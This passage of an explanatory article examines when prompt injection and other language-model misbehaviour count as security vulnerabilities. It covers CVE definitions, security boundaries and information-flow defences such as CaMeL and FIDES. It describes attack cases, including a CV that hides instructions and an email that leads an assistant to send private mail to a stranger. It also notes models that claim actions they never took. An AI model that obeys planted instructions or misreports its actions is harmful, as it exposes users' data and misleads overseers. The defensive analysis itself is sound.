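# When a language model's misbehaviour counts as a security vulnerability

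## What is a vulnerability, and why do language models make it hard to say?

A security vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to do harm, by reading or altering data they have no right to, or by stopping the product from working. Software companies and the volunteers who maintain open-source projects receive reports of suspected weaknesses from outside researchers. They must decide whether each report describes a vulnerability, which needs a fix, or expected behaviour, which falls within the product's design. Long practice has made many of these decisions routine. They are harder for products built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people can get these products to misbehave just by writing to them, and much of the misbehaviour harms nobody.

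### How a language-model product is put together

A language model is a statistical program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On its own, it keeps no record of past conversations and cannot act on anything. Developers build a product by adding parts around the model. They write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the product places before the user's words, such as instructions to answer questions about train travel and be polite. The context window contains everything the model can take into account for one reply, including the system prompt and the conversation so far.

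Many products also fetch material such as web pages, documents or emails and paste it into the context window as retrieved content. A model connected to tools is called an agent. To use a tool, for instance to search a mailbox, the model writes a request in a set format, and ordinary program code carries out the request and pastes the result into the context window. To give the model memory, the product usually saves notes from one conversation and pastes them into later ones. The developer's rules, the user's question, a stranger's web page and last month's notes therefore all reach the model as text in the same window. The conventional software around the model handles logins, permissions and databases, and it can have conventional flaws.

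### Injection, jailbreak and hallucination

In direct prompt injection, a user's input overrides the developer's instructions to the model. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and its entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, gives a harmless example. An application asks its user for the numbers of two catalogue entries and has a model explain the difference between them. One user types the numbers and adds a request for a pirate's haiku about a parrot. The model explains the difference and then writes the haiku.

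In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the model reads on a user's behalf. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model complies, even though the candidate never accesses the recruiter's system.

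A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content its maker trained or configured it to refuse. Someone who talks a children's homework helper into swearing has jailbroken it. A hallucination is a false statement that the model presents as fact, such as the plot of a novel that nobody wrote, and it can happen without an attacker.

People in the field do not use these words consistently. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) explained that it refers to products that combine trusted instructions with untrusted text, and complained that many people take it to mean any bad prompt typed into a chatbot. Willison (2024) had already published a post to distinguish injection from jailbreaking. But *LLM01*, from an earlier edition of a ranking of risks by the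 non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection. In OWASP's current edition, published in August 2026, the term covers any input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. That includes both the parrot haiku and the theft of a company's files, so readers can tell very little about how serious a report is from the label "prompt injection".

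### Bugs, weaknesses, vulnerabilities and exploits

Security engineers classify harm by which of three properties it violates. Confidentiality fails when someone reads data they have no right to read. Integrity fails when someone changes data, or a system's behaviour, without the right to do so. Availability fails when people entitled to use a system cannot use it. For example, a thief who copies a mailbox breaches its confidentiality, and one who rewrites its messages breaches its integrity.

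A bug is any mistake that makes a program do something its developers did not intend. Most bugs, such as a calendar printing the wrong weekday, have nothing to do with security. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. A weakness becomes a vulnerability when it produces a flaw that an attacker can exploit to harm one of the three properties. An exploit is the input or program the attacker uses to do this. Design decisions, configuration and unexpected interactions between systems can also cause vulnerabilities, even without a coding mistake, according to *Vulnerability*, a guidance page from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

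The international CVE Program gives publicly disclosed vulnerabilities identifying numbers, known as CVEs, so that everyone can refer to a flaw by the same name. The organisations that assign the numbers use the definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August. The definition has two parts. The first describes weaknesses that someone can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The second describes conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

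The two halves call for different evidence. For the first, an assessor looks for a result, such as leaked data, a changed record or a stopped service. For the second, the assessor looks for a rule and asks whether the product let someone break it. The rule may be unwritten. MITRE describes a security policy as the set of valid behaviours, properties and resources for a product in operation, and adds that it is generally implicit in the code or in the programmer's assumptions. For example, few companies write down that one customer may not read another's invoices, but everyone understands that this is a rule.

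Older definitions emphasised harm more. NIST's *Vulnerabilities*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, gives a CVE definition that contains only the harm half. Under that definition, the weakness is in "computational logic" and fixing it typically involves changing code. The policy half matches CERT/CC's definition word for word and raises the old question of whose policy to apply. An early CVE Program document separated "universal" vulnerabilities, which count as vulnerabilities under any reasonable security policy, from "exposures", which violate only some reasonable policies.

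The current definition joins its two halves with a semicolon, which leaves open whether a flaw must satisfy both. Another of the CVE Program's rules suggests that one is enough. Under that rule, conditions with no security impact should not count as vulnerabilities, but the examples of impact include more access for an attacker, less availability of a target, "or another violation of security policy". On that reading, a broken policy is itself a kind of harm, so identifying a vulnerability depends heavily on knowing the product's policy.

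### Instructions and data in one stream

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a flaw that shows what a firm separation looks like. Programs use SQL to communicate with databases. Suppose a shop's website builds each query by pasting whatever a visitor types in the search box into a line of SQL. A visitor who types fragments of SQL instead of a product name can get the database to run them, and may be able to read or change everything in it.

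Programmers have a reliable fix, the parameterised query. OWASP's *Query Parameterization* explains that they define the SQL code first and pass in the visitor's text separately, so the database can tell code from data whatever the visitor types. If the visitor enters a valid SQL command, the database just searches for a product with that name. Programmers took time to adopt this fix. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of break-ins passed before better defaults made the flaw rare on websites.

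A language model has no second channel of this kind. Developers label which text comes from them, which from the user and which from a document, and model makers train models to give the labels weight, but this only makes a model more likely to respect them. David C argues that inside the model there is no distinction between data and instructions, "only ever 'next token'", and that current models enforce no security boundary between the two within a prompt. Research that Willison summarised found that models judge who is speaking partly by the style of the text. Rewriting passages to look less like the expected format cut the average success rate of one set of attacks from 61% to 10%.

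Defences therefore make attacks less likely to succeed but don't rule them out. Developers can scan incoming text for attacks, mark outside content more clearly, or train the model to put the developer's instructions first. Willison objects that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because an attacker keeps trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

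MITRE is more hopeful about the remedy and rates the "proper sanitization" of user input as highly effective. It is effective in the haiku example, but only because the application needs two catalogue numbers and no free text. A short check can reject anything else, so the parrot never appears. A product that reads letters has to accept free text, and for products of that sort David C's pessimism looks better founded.

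David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program that one party tricks into using the authority it holds from another. Developers can repair a classical confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so the sensible course is to limit what it can do once confused. Similarly, OWASP's 2026 advice is to design the surrounding system on the assumption that someone will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary.

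It is awkward to treat the mixing of instructions and data as a vulnerability in itself, because any product that feeds outside text to a model has it to some degree. MITRE lists it as a weakness. A weakness may or may not lead to a vulnerability in a given product, as Cisco noted in 2024 when describing the first AI entries in MITRE's catalogue. The entry CWE-1427 covers products that build their prompts so that the model fails to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directives. MITRE calls the consequences "entirely contextual", and they range from an offensive word to an outsider running code on the machine. MITRE also cautions that indirect injection and jailbreaks may have a different root cause and belong under another entry.

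The records that cite the entry are just as varied, so the catalogue number alone is a poor guide to what went wrong. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in the vulnerability database of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 32 of them in early December 2026. In one, rated 4.3 out of 10 for severity, a logged-in user could get a monitoring product's assistant to disclose its system prompt. In another, rated 8.8, an outsider might have run commands in a customer's hosted development environment on Kiro Web, an Amazon coding product. A third, which looks like a filing error, describes a flaw in the way an IBM operating system calls program libraries and mentions no language model.

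### Loose intentions and varying output

Both halves of the CVE definition depend on some idea of what the product should do. In conventional software, much of that idea is in the code. A permission check, for example, specifies who may open a file, and anyone can see whether the check worked. For a language model, the idea of what its replies should be is in its training and in a system prompt written in ordinary prose. Another of MITRE's examples for CWE-1427 is a joke-telling agent with a system prompt instructing it to give replies "balancing hilarity with helpfulness", and no assessor could say at what point a joke breaks that rule.

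It is also unclear which of the developer's wishes are security policy. MITRE describes products that fail to check a model's output against the "intended security, content, or privacy policy" in a neighbouring catalogue entry, but the CVE definition mentions only security policy. A company that tells its chatbot never to discuss competitors has set a content policy, and a customer who gets the chatbot to discuss them breaks it without obviously gaining access to anything. Another company might put unreleased prices in its system prompt and tell the chatbot not to discuss them, intending that instruction to protect a secret. The two instructions could be worded almost identically, and the model would handle them in the same way.

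A model can also give different answers to the same question, because it assigns a probability to each possible next token and most products pick among the likely ones partly at random. The context window changes too, as the conversation, retrieved content and stored notes change. MITRE advises testers to run the same case several times and to repeat the tests whenever the developer adopts a new model or updates the old one. It adds that nobody can confirm that dangerous behaviour is gone without thorough testing and continuous monitoring. In the Kiro Web case, the flaw mattered in combination with agents running particular models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, so a customer who had chosen a different model might never have seen it.

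Some conventional software flaws appear only when the timing of two operations happens to conflict, and engineers still call them vulnerabilities. But an engineer can usually point to the lines of code at fault and explain why the failure is rare. When a language model follows a planted instruction in one run out of fifty, there may be no such lines to find. Under the definition, a weakness counts if someone *can* exploit it, with no minimum success rate, so the model's maker must judge whether a rare result is a flaw or just chance. The rarity also makes it harder for the person who reports the result to reproduce it.

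### One message, four outcomes

Suppose a company hosts an email assistant for many customers. The assistant can read and search its user's mailbox and send mail in the user's name. An attacker with no account at the company emails one of these users and includes instructions meant for the assistant. When the user asks for a summary of new mail, the product pastes the attacker's message into the context window with the others, and the model follows the instructions. Any of four things might happen next.

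- Outcome A: the assistant writes something silly, such as a summary in pirate verse.
- Outcome B: the assistant gives the user a slanted summary, which praises the attacker's business offer and leaves out a rival's.
- Outcome C: the assistant searches the user's mailbox and sends what it finds to the attacker.
- Outcome D: the assistant opens a mailbox that belongs to another customer of the company and reads the mail there.

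The attacker and the route by which the message reached the model are the same in each case. In A the developer did not intend verse, but the user loses only a few seconds. Whether the verse harms integrity depends on whether the company has promised anything about the wording of a summary. In B the user may sign with the wrong supplier, which is a real loss, although no data left the mailbox. Models also produce lopsided summaries when nobody has attacked them, so the user might struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary error.

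In C, private mail reaches someone with no right to it, yet the assistant had permission to search the mailbox and send mail, and no password or access check failed. David C's advice would have prevented this at the design stage by keeping privileged tools away from any model that is processing mail from strangers. It would also remove much of the reason for having an email assistant. D could not happen through a misled model alone, because the company's mail service must also have granted a request for a mailbox that this user had no right to open.

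## What is a security boundary, and which parts of an LLM product are one?

A security boundary is a separation between parties or components with different rights that the product's maker promises to enforce. In the email example, the mail service's check on who may open a mailbox is a security boundary, and the assistant crosses it in outcome D by opening another customer's mailbox. Outcome A, a summary in pirate verse, crosses no boundary because no part of the product guarantees the style of a summary. A measure that makes attacks harder or rarer without a promise to stop them, such as an instruction telling the model to ignore commands in emails, is a mitigation. An attacker who gets past a mitigation is closer to doing harm but has not broken through anything the maker promised would hold.

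### Where the idea comes from

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described how a computer could enforce such a promise. It was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. Until then the Air Force had mostly kept outsiders away from its computers and given everyone inside the same clearance. That would not stop a malicious user with a valid account. Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list amounts to a grid, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

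The mechanism must be tamper-proof, handle every request, and be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely. Anderson found that a Honeywell operating system of the day fell short. It had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to test fully, and it suspended its memory checks during most of the work it did for users.

A language model would also fall short if a developer relied on it to decide who may do what. Nobody can test it completely, and the text it judges can change how it judges. Anderson's warning about "tiger teams", groups of specialists who try to break into a system, applies to models too. If such a team fails to break in, the system's security is still unknown, because the result depends so much on the team's skill.

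Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), defined several terms that engineers still use. Authenticating people means verifying who they are, and authorising them means granting them access to particular information. Confinement means letting a borrowed program use data while preventing it from releasing the data to anyone else. An email assistant is a borrowed program in this sense, and outcome C, in which it sends private mail to a stranger, is a failure of confinement.

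No company can promise to stop every attack, so it helps researchers to know which separations a company will defend. Microsoft published its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* in 2018 for this purpose. For each report, Microsoft asks whether the flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether the flaw is severe enough. If both are true, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance. Otherwise, by default, it only considers the flaw for a later version of Windows. In the June 2018 draft, Microsoft worded the first question more bluntly, asking whether a flaw violated "a promise made by a security boundary", according to The Register's *Microsoft reveals which Windows bugs it might decide not to fix* (2018).

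Microsoft lists ten security boundaries in Windows. For example, one user may not read or alter another's data without authorisation, and a website may not access another site's data. A component that Microsoft hasn't named as a boundary isn't one, even if it looks like one. Windows Server Containers, for instance, keep programs apart, but Microsoft doesn't promise that they will protect customers from attacks by one another, and it recommends a stronger kind of container for that.

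Microsoft also lists defence-in-depth features, and it doesn't promise to fix ways around them. They include address space layout randomisation, which makes it hard for attackers to predict where a program keeps things in memory, and User Account Control, the window that asks for an administrator's consent before a system-wide change. Microsoft reasons that getting past one of these features poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker must also break a boundary or trick a person. It still pays researchers bug bounties for reporting ways around many of these features, even though it doesn't class such a bypass as a broken boundary.

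### Ten candidates in a language-model product

A language-model product needs a similar list. One way to sort its parts is to imagine that an attacker can choose every word the model writes, and ask which restrictions would still hold. This assumption is only slightly pessimistic. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article on securing agents, advises developers to assume that anything an agent can do at its user's request could also result from a model's mistake or an attacker's injection. The table below applies the test to ten common parts.

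| Part of the product | What it restricts | Does enforcement depend on the model complying? | Boundary or mitigation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Who can use an account | No. Ordinary code checks a password or other credential | Boundary |
| Per-user and per-tenant authorisation | Which records each user, or each customer organisation (tenant), can reach | No, if the service takes the user's identity from the login | Boundary |
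| Token scopes | What a credential lets the agent do at another service, such as reading mail but not sending it | No. The other service checks the credential | Boundary |
| Sandbox | Which files and programs the agent's commands can touch | No. The operating system or similar software blocks the rest | Boundary, if the maker promises that it will hold |
| Network allowlist | Which servers the agent can contact | No. Network software refuses other connections | Boundary |
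| Approval prompt | Which actions can go ahead without a person's consent | No, but the outcome depends on the person | Depends on what the maker promises |
| Browser origin | Which websites' scripts can read which websites' data | No. The browser enforces it | Boundary between sites, but it does not restrain an agent that works across them |
| System prompt | How the model behaves in this product | Yes | Mitigation |
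| Refusal training | What content the model will produce | Yes | Mitigation |
| Injection classifier | Which text reaches the model | Not on the main model, but on another model's guess | Mitigation |

The email assistant's search tool shows why the condition attached to authorisation matters. Suppose the tool accepts a search term and a mailbox. If the mail service checks the mailbox against the logged-in user, a misled model can't get into anyone else's. If the service searches whichever mailbox the model specifies without checking, the developer has in effect left access control to the model, and outcome D becomes possible.

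Token scopes limit the damage in advance. To protect against indirect injection, Microsoft advises developers to give an agent only the privileges its task needs, only when it needs them, and to remove them after each use. An assistant with a read-only token can't send mail, whatever the model writes. But a scope can't separate good from bad uses of a permission the agent needs. Network allowlists have the same limit. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on protecting company agents, gives the example of a system that permits outgoing mail, where a misled agent can still send sensitive data in a plausible email.

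Sandboxes differ in what they cover. In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, called a limit on writing files a "clear security boundary". Without explicit permission, the agent could write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders, but it could read files elsewhere. A researcher who got the agent to write outside that folder without permission would therefore have breached the boundary, but one who only got it to read a file outside would not.

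Browsers stop one site's scripts from reading another site's data. An agent that operates the browser for a logged-in user can read a page on one site and type what it finds into another. This moves data between the sites without any script breaking the browser's rule.

Approval prompts are the hardest of the ten to classify. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that people must follow before they get access, creating an opportunity for human judgment. Ordinary code can guarantee that an agent waits for the user's answer, but not that the answer is sensible. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) warns that frequent prompts lead to confirmation fatigue and leave room for attackers to trick the user.

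If the maker promises that a product will ask before sending mail, and it sends mail without asking, that looks like a broken boundary. The confirmation prompt has still worked if the user sees it and approves a harmful message. Even the first case depends on what the maker has promised to fix. Microsoft, for example, doesn't commit to fixing ways around User Account Control in Windows.

### Guarantees and probabilities

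Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, similarly distinguishes deterministic from probabilistic defences. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack will fail, even if the product's model behaves unpredictably. A probabilistic defence only makes an attack less likely to succeed. Microsoft counts system prompts, Spotlighting and Prompt Shields as probabilistic. Spotlighting is its method of marking outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions, and Prompt Shields is its injection classifier.

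Access controls are deterministic, as are blocks on known routes for exfiltration (moving data to a party who has no right to it). After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that images in an assistant's output could carry a user's data to an attacker, Microsoft blocked that route outright and looked for similar ones. Attackers might still fool the model, but they could no longer get data out that way.

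Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but it also uses probabilistic ones because nobody yet knows how to detect every injection with certainty. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a USENIX Security paper, reports that attackers have beaten published filters by adapting their text to a known defence. The paper is cited in *PACE* (2026), a study of tool-using agents.

In an article for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C also favours deterministic safeguards, and advises taking as the worst case whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. David C is wary of filters that block known attack phrases, because an attack can be rephrased in endless ways. The article also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice.

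Probabilistic defences are still useful. An attacker will probably need several attempts to get past them, and David C recommends logging failed tool calls so that developers can spot an attack early. But the maker already knows that classifiers miss things, so a researcher who reports only that some text got past one has added nothing new. The CVE Program has a separate rule for such imperfect mitigations.

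### The confused deputy

In outcome C, no access check fails, because the assistant acts with the user's rights while it follows the attacker's instructions. This problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could use a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file in which the compiler would save debugging information. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to that directory, where the company's billing records were also stored. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging information. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote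 the billing records.

Hardy found that the code that saved the debugging information was correct when its programmers wrote it, and that customers had good reasons to name files in other directories. He concluded that the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the customer and some from Tymshare, and it had no way to specify which authority a given request to the operating system should use. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two sets of rights, but some programs needed more than two.

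Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and grants access to it. The customer would give the compiler a ticket for a file instead of the file's name. A customer with no right to the billing file would not have a ticket for it.

Capabilities would prevent outcome D, because the user has no ticket for another customer's mailbox. They help less with outcome C, because the user has good reason to give the assistant tickets to read the mailbox and send mail. The compiler's programmers knew which parts of their code wrote the statistics and the customer's output, so they could have attached the right ticket to each. But when a model writes a request to send an email, the request doesn't show whether the user's words or a stranger's led to it.

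### Influence without authority

The failure in outcome C is easier to describe by tracing the flow of information. Content from some party, P, caused an effect that P had no authority to cause. To apply this information-flow test, an assessor has to find out whose content it was, whether the effect would have happened without it, and whether someone entitled to grant P authority over that effect had done so.

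The question of authority is essential because influence alone is normal. As Microsoft points out, developers put text into a model's context window to influence the output. A summary that ignored the emails would be useless. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, describes the goal as preventing "unauthorized influence" by untrusted data over actions such as privileged tool calls and changes to memory.

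Users can also delegate their authority to others. If a user asks an agent to complete today's tasks on a shared to-do list, the people who wrote the list get some say in what the agent does. Some products build in this delegation, such as coding tools that trust everything in a folder once the user has approved it. Where nobody has delegated authority, David C favours giving a model only the privileges of the party whose content it is processing.

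In outcome A, the attacker changed the style of a summary that also covered other people's messages. A sender has no authority to do that, so this is a violation, but a trivial one. The test alone is therefore not enough to decide whether a report needs a security fix. Microsoft considers an injection a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as exfiltration or an action the user did not intend.

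Outcome B is more serious. A sender can reasonably expect the summary to mention the merits of their offer, but has no authority to have a rival's offer left out. To distinguish an attack from an ordinary error, a researcher could generate the summary many times with and without the message, and compare how often the rival's offer is missing.

In outcome C, the attacker's message caused a mailbox search and an outgoing email, both of which only the user had the authority to order. Outcome D also fails the test, but the assessor hardly needs the test there, because the mail service would have been at fault even if there had been no attacker and the user had asked for the other customer's mail.

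### Software that keeps track of origins

Software can enforce part of this test if it records where data came from. In information-flow control, every piece of data carries an integrity label, such as "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, such as a list of the people who may read it. When the agent combines data, the software combines the labels and takes the more cautious result. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) writes the order of the integrity labels as T ⊑ U, where T is trusted and U untrusted, so anything made from both is untrusted. For confidentiality, only people on every list may read the result.

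Microsoft gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has emailed to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the people who may read its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent may not send the reply to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into the original email, the intersection would be {Alex, Marco}, and the reply could go out.

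Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels against a set of rules, then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person. The policy engine is ordinary code, and the attacker can't change the labels by writing persuasive text. In outcome C, the attacker's email would make the assistant's context untrusted, and a rule against emailing outsiders from an untrusted context would prevent the theft. The unwritten expectation about whose instructions count would then be a boundary that software enforces, much as Anderson's reference monitor would.

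The drawback is that one stranger's email can make everything that follows untrusted. The assistant could then no longer email outsiders by itself, even to send replies the user wants. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce this problem with an arrangement Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model decides what to do and a separate model without access to tools reads untrusted text.

In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, the first model turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is conventional software, carries out the plan. If the plan needs something from an email, such as a date, the second model extracts it and the interpreter stores it. A stranger's email therefore can't add steps to the plan, but it might still corrupt the data that a legitimate step uses, for example by supplying the wrong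 address for a message. To deal with this, CaMeL tags every value with its sources and permitted readers and checks the tags against a policy before each tool call, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the design.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides less from the first model. Its software replaces a tool's result with a variable name only if the result would change the context's label and so restrict what the agent can do next. The second model can answer questions about the hidden data, but only in a fixed format that leaves little room for an attacker's instructions.

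Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks and attacks for agents. With appropriate policies, it stopped every injection attack in the benchmark. Without policy checks, practical attacks worked against every design compared, including FIDES, so hiding text was not enough. The guarantee also assumes that attackers cannot alter the user's messages, the agent's configuration or the descriptions of its tools.

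### What the tracking costs

These designs make agents somewhat less useful. With policy checks turned off, the extra machinery in FIDES reduced its task performance by 6.3% compared with a basic agent. This figure leaves out tasks that a policy would block. With policies enforced, FIDES completed on average 8% more tasks than the basic agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more using o1. Both models are now well out of date, but the results suggest that careful hiding recovers much of the usefulness that strict rules would otherwise remove.

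Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks that take the same steps whatever the data contains from tasks where the agent must see the data to know what to do. Completing today's items on a to-do list is of the second kind, so an agent that hides every result from the model that chooses its actions can't do it. If the agent shows that model the list, and a stranger could have written part of it, the context becomes untrusted and the user may have to approve the actions that follow.

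The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that existing methods of tracking information slow agents down substantially, and that designers have to avoid labelling too much data as untrusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* reports that features of Python make it hard to prove in advance that information flows only where it should.

Each tool also needs labels and a policy, which takes time. Microsoft (2026) released FIDES in May as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, and noted that most agents in use relied on a defensive system prompt or a home-made allowlist. Microsoft and GitHub have also added experimental support for FIDES to GitHub's command-line coding agent, but it covers only some tools.

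The labels and rules can be wrong. In Microsoft's work with GitHub, files from private code repositories count as trusted, although an employee could have copied a stranger's text into one of them. Another of Microsoft's example policies allows an agent with an untrusted context to post in a chat channel if everyone in the channel is allowed to read the content. This rule protects secrets, but a planted instruction might still lead the agent to post a false announcement.

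Influence can also be hard to trace. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, point out that untrusted content spreads through paraphrase, through its effect on the agent's decisions and through notes saved for later sessions. Their system, NeuroTaint, detected such flows substantially better than FIDES on their own benchmark of 400 scenarios. It works offline, so it is better suited to helping an assessor establish what caused an action than to stopping it.

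None of these systems would prevent outcome B. The slanted summary goes straight to the user, and there is no further tool call for a policy to block. The software could label the summary as untrusted, but any summary of a stranger's email would carry the same label.

### Can an unenforceable boundary be a boundary?

Sceptics can object that a boundary no one can yet enforce is not a boundary. Microsoft's boundaries in Windows are separations it is prepared to defend with security updates, and Anderson saw no basis for certifying a mechanism that engineers can't test completely. If makers promised that a stranger's text would never influence a model against the user's wishes, they would all be breaking that promise all the time, and the label "vulnerability" would no longer help anyone decide what to fix first. David C's argument that language models are inherently confusable supports this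 objection.

The reply is that users still rely on the separation. People who connect a mailbox to an assistant assume that strangers can't take control of it by sending an email, and many would not connect it otherwise. Microsoft's severity classification for Windows has a "security assurance" category for features that customers expect to protect them because Microsoft has said or implied that they can rely on them. It rates shortcomings in these assurances as moderate. The second half of the CVE definition, which refers to an "implicit security policy", allows for the same idea. A company that sells an assistant for business email has at least implied that strangers won't be able to operate it, even if its documentation warns that no defence is perfect.

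For outcome C, the reply is stronger than the objection. CaMeL and FIDES show that makers can enforce the separation for many tool calls, and a maker could always have left out the tool for sending mail. People who say that no one can enforce this boundary usually mean that no one can do so while keeping every feature. The objection still holds for outcome B, because no software can guarantee a fair summary. A maker can reasonably promise that a stranger's email won't make the assistant send the user's mail to the stranger, but it can't yet promise that the email will never slant a summary.

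## What must a report demonstrate?

A convincing report shows that an attack on the real product harms someone other than the attacker. Security teams call this demonstrated impact. Triage staff assess a report first, deciding whether it is valid, how severe it is and who should handle it. They often can't tell from a screenshot of a chat whether anything happened outside the chat.

### The parts of a convincing report

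Outcome C, in which the email assistant sends private mail to a stranger, is a good model for a report because each part is easy to state.

| What the report should establish | Outcome C, reported well | What would weaken the report |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A person with no account at the company | The attacker and the victim are the same person |
| Way in | An ordinary email, which anyone can send | The victim has to paste the attacker's text into the assistant |
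| Boundary crossed | A stranger's text caused a mailbox search and an outgoing message, which only the user may order | The sender had a right to cause the effect |
| Harm | Private mail arrived at the attacker's server | The assistant wrote that it had sent the mail |
| The victim's part | The user asked for a summary and approved nothing | The user saw the outgoing message and approved it |

A report can be valid even if the attack it describes is hard to carry out. A March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* based rewards on an attack's impact and probability. To judge probability, Google considered what the attacker needed beforehand, such as a victim's ID or access to the victim's device, and how likely the victim was to notice. A high-impact attack could earn up to $13,337 if its probability was high, and still earned $1,337 if its probability was low.

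The victim's clicks matter because each one is a chance for the attack to fail. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems rates an injection as Critical if it steals another user's data with no action by the victim, and as Important, one level lower, if the victim must click at least once. Clicks matter less in Microsoft's classification for Windows, which treats following a link in an email or previewing a message as normal behaviour and reserves "extensive user interaction" for actions such as typing in a web address or clicking through a decision dialog.

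For approvals, the Windows classification depends only on whether the user saw any prompt, not on how clear it was or how likely people are to click through it. That rule is simple to apply, but it suits agents badly because people who are asked to approve many actions tend to stop reading the prompts. A report on an agent should therefore include what the prompt showed. A "Send email?" prompt without the recipient's address gives the user little chance to catch data theft.

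### Effects in the attacker's own session

Many reports fail because the only person affected is the one who typed the input. Someone who gets an assistant to insult them, or to summarise their own mail against the developer's instructions, has gained no new access. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gave this as one reason Google's bug bounty programme left out jailbreaks. Jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes the harm to users hard to assess.

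Conventional scoring leads to the same result. FIRST, the non-profit that maintains the most widely used severity score, tells analysts to count only the increase in access that an attack brings, so an attack that brings none scores zero. If an attacker could already read a file and can now change it too, the analyst scores only the ability to change it.

A report of an own-session attack can succeed if the attack reaches something that belongs to someone else. For example, a user might get a chatbot to reveal another customer's question, or run a command on the company's servers outside the sandbox. The victim is then the other customer or the company, even though the attacker is the only person in the session.

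Researchers also use their own accounts to imitate a victim. A researcher who emails a hostile message to a second account, and opens it there with the assistant, has shown an attack by one party on another, even though the same person owns both accounts. The report should explain that the second account represents the victim, because a reader who sees one name on both accounts may think the researcher affected only their own session.

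### Why the model's own account is weak evidence

A person reading a chat may be unable to tell an invented leak from a real one, because a language model produces plausible text. When asked to "show me the secret configuration file", the model can invent a realistic-looking file with a name, settings and a password. It can also write that it has deleted a folder or forwarded a message when it has made no tool call.

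The 2024 rules of OpenAI's security bounty excluded reports in which a model pretended to reveal secrets, to do bad things, or to be a computer running code. ChatGPT could also run real Python code in a sandbox by design, so a genuine command result did not prove a break-in either. Researchers who believed they had run code outside the sandbox had to include the output of a standard command that identifies the operating system. The rules described the output this command gives inside the sandbox, including a version number from 2016.

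This check catches researchers who mistake the sandbox for OpenAI's servers. It is less reliable for detecting made-up output, because a model can write output for a command it never ran. Information the model could not have guessed is stronger evidence that the command ran.

A model's account can still be a useful lead, but a researcher has to test it. In August 2026 Microsoft fixed a flaw in its Copilot assistants that let attackers steal data through a crafted link. Researchers at the security company Varonis had learned of the flaw from Copilot's answers to their questions, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), a summary written by an AI system.

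### Planted data and server logs

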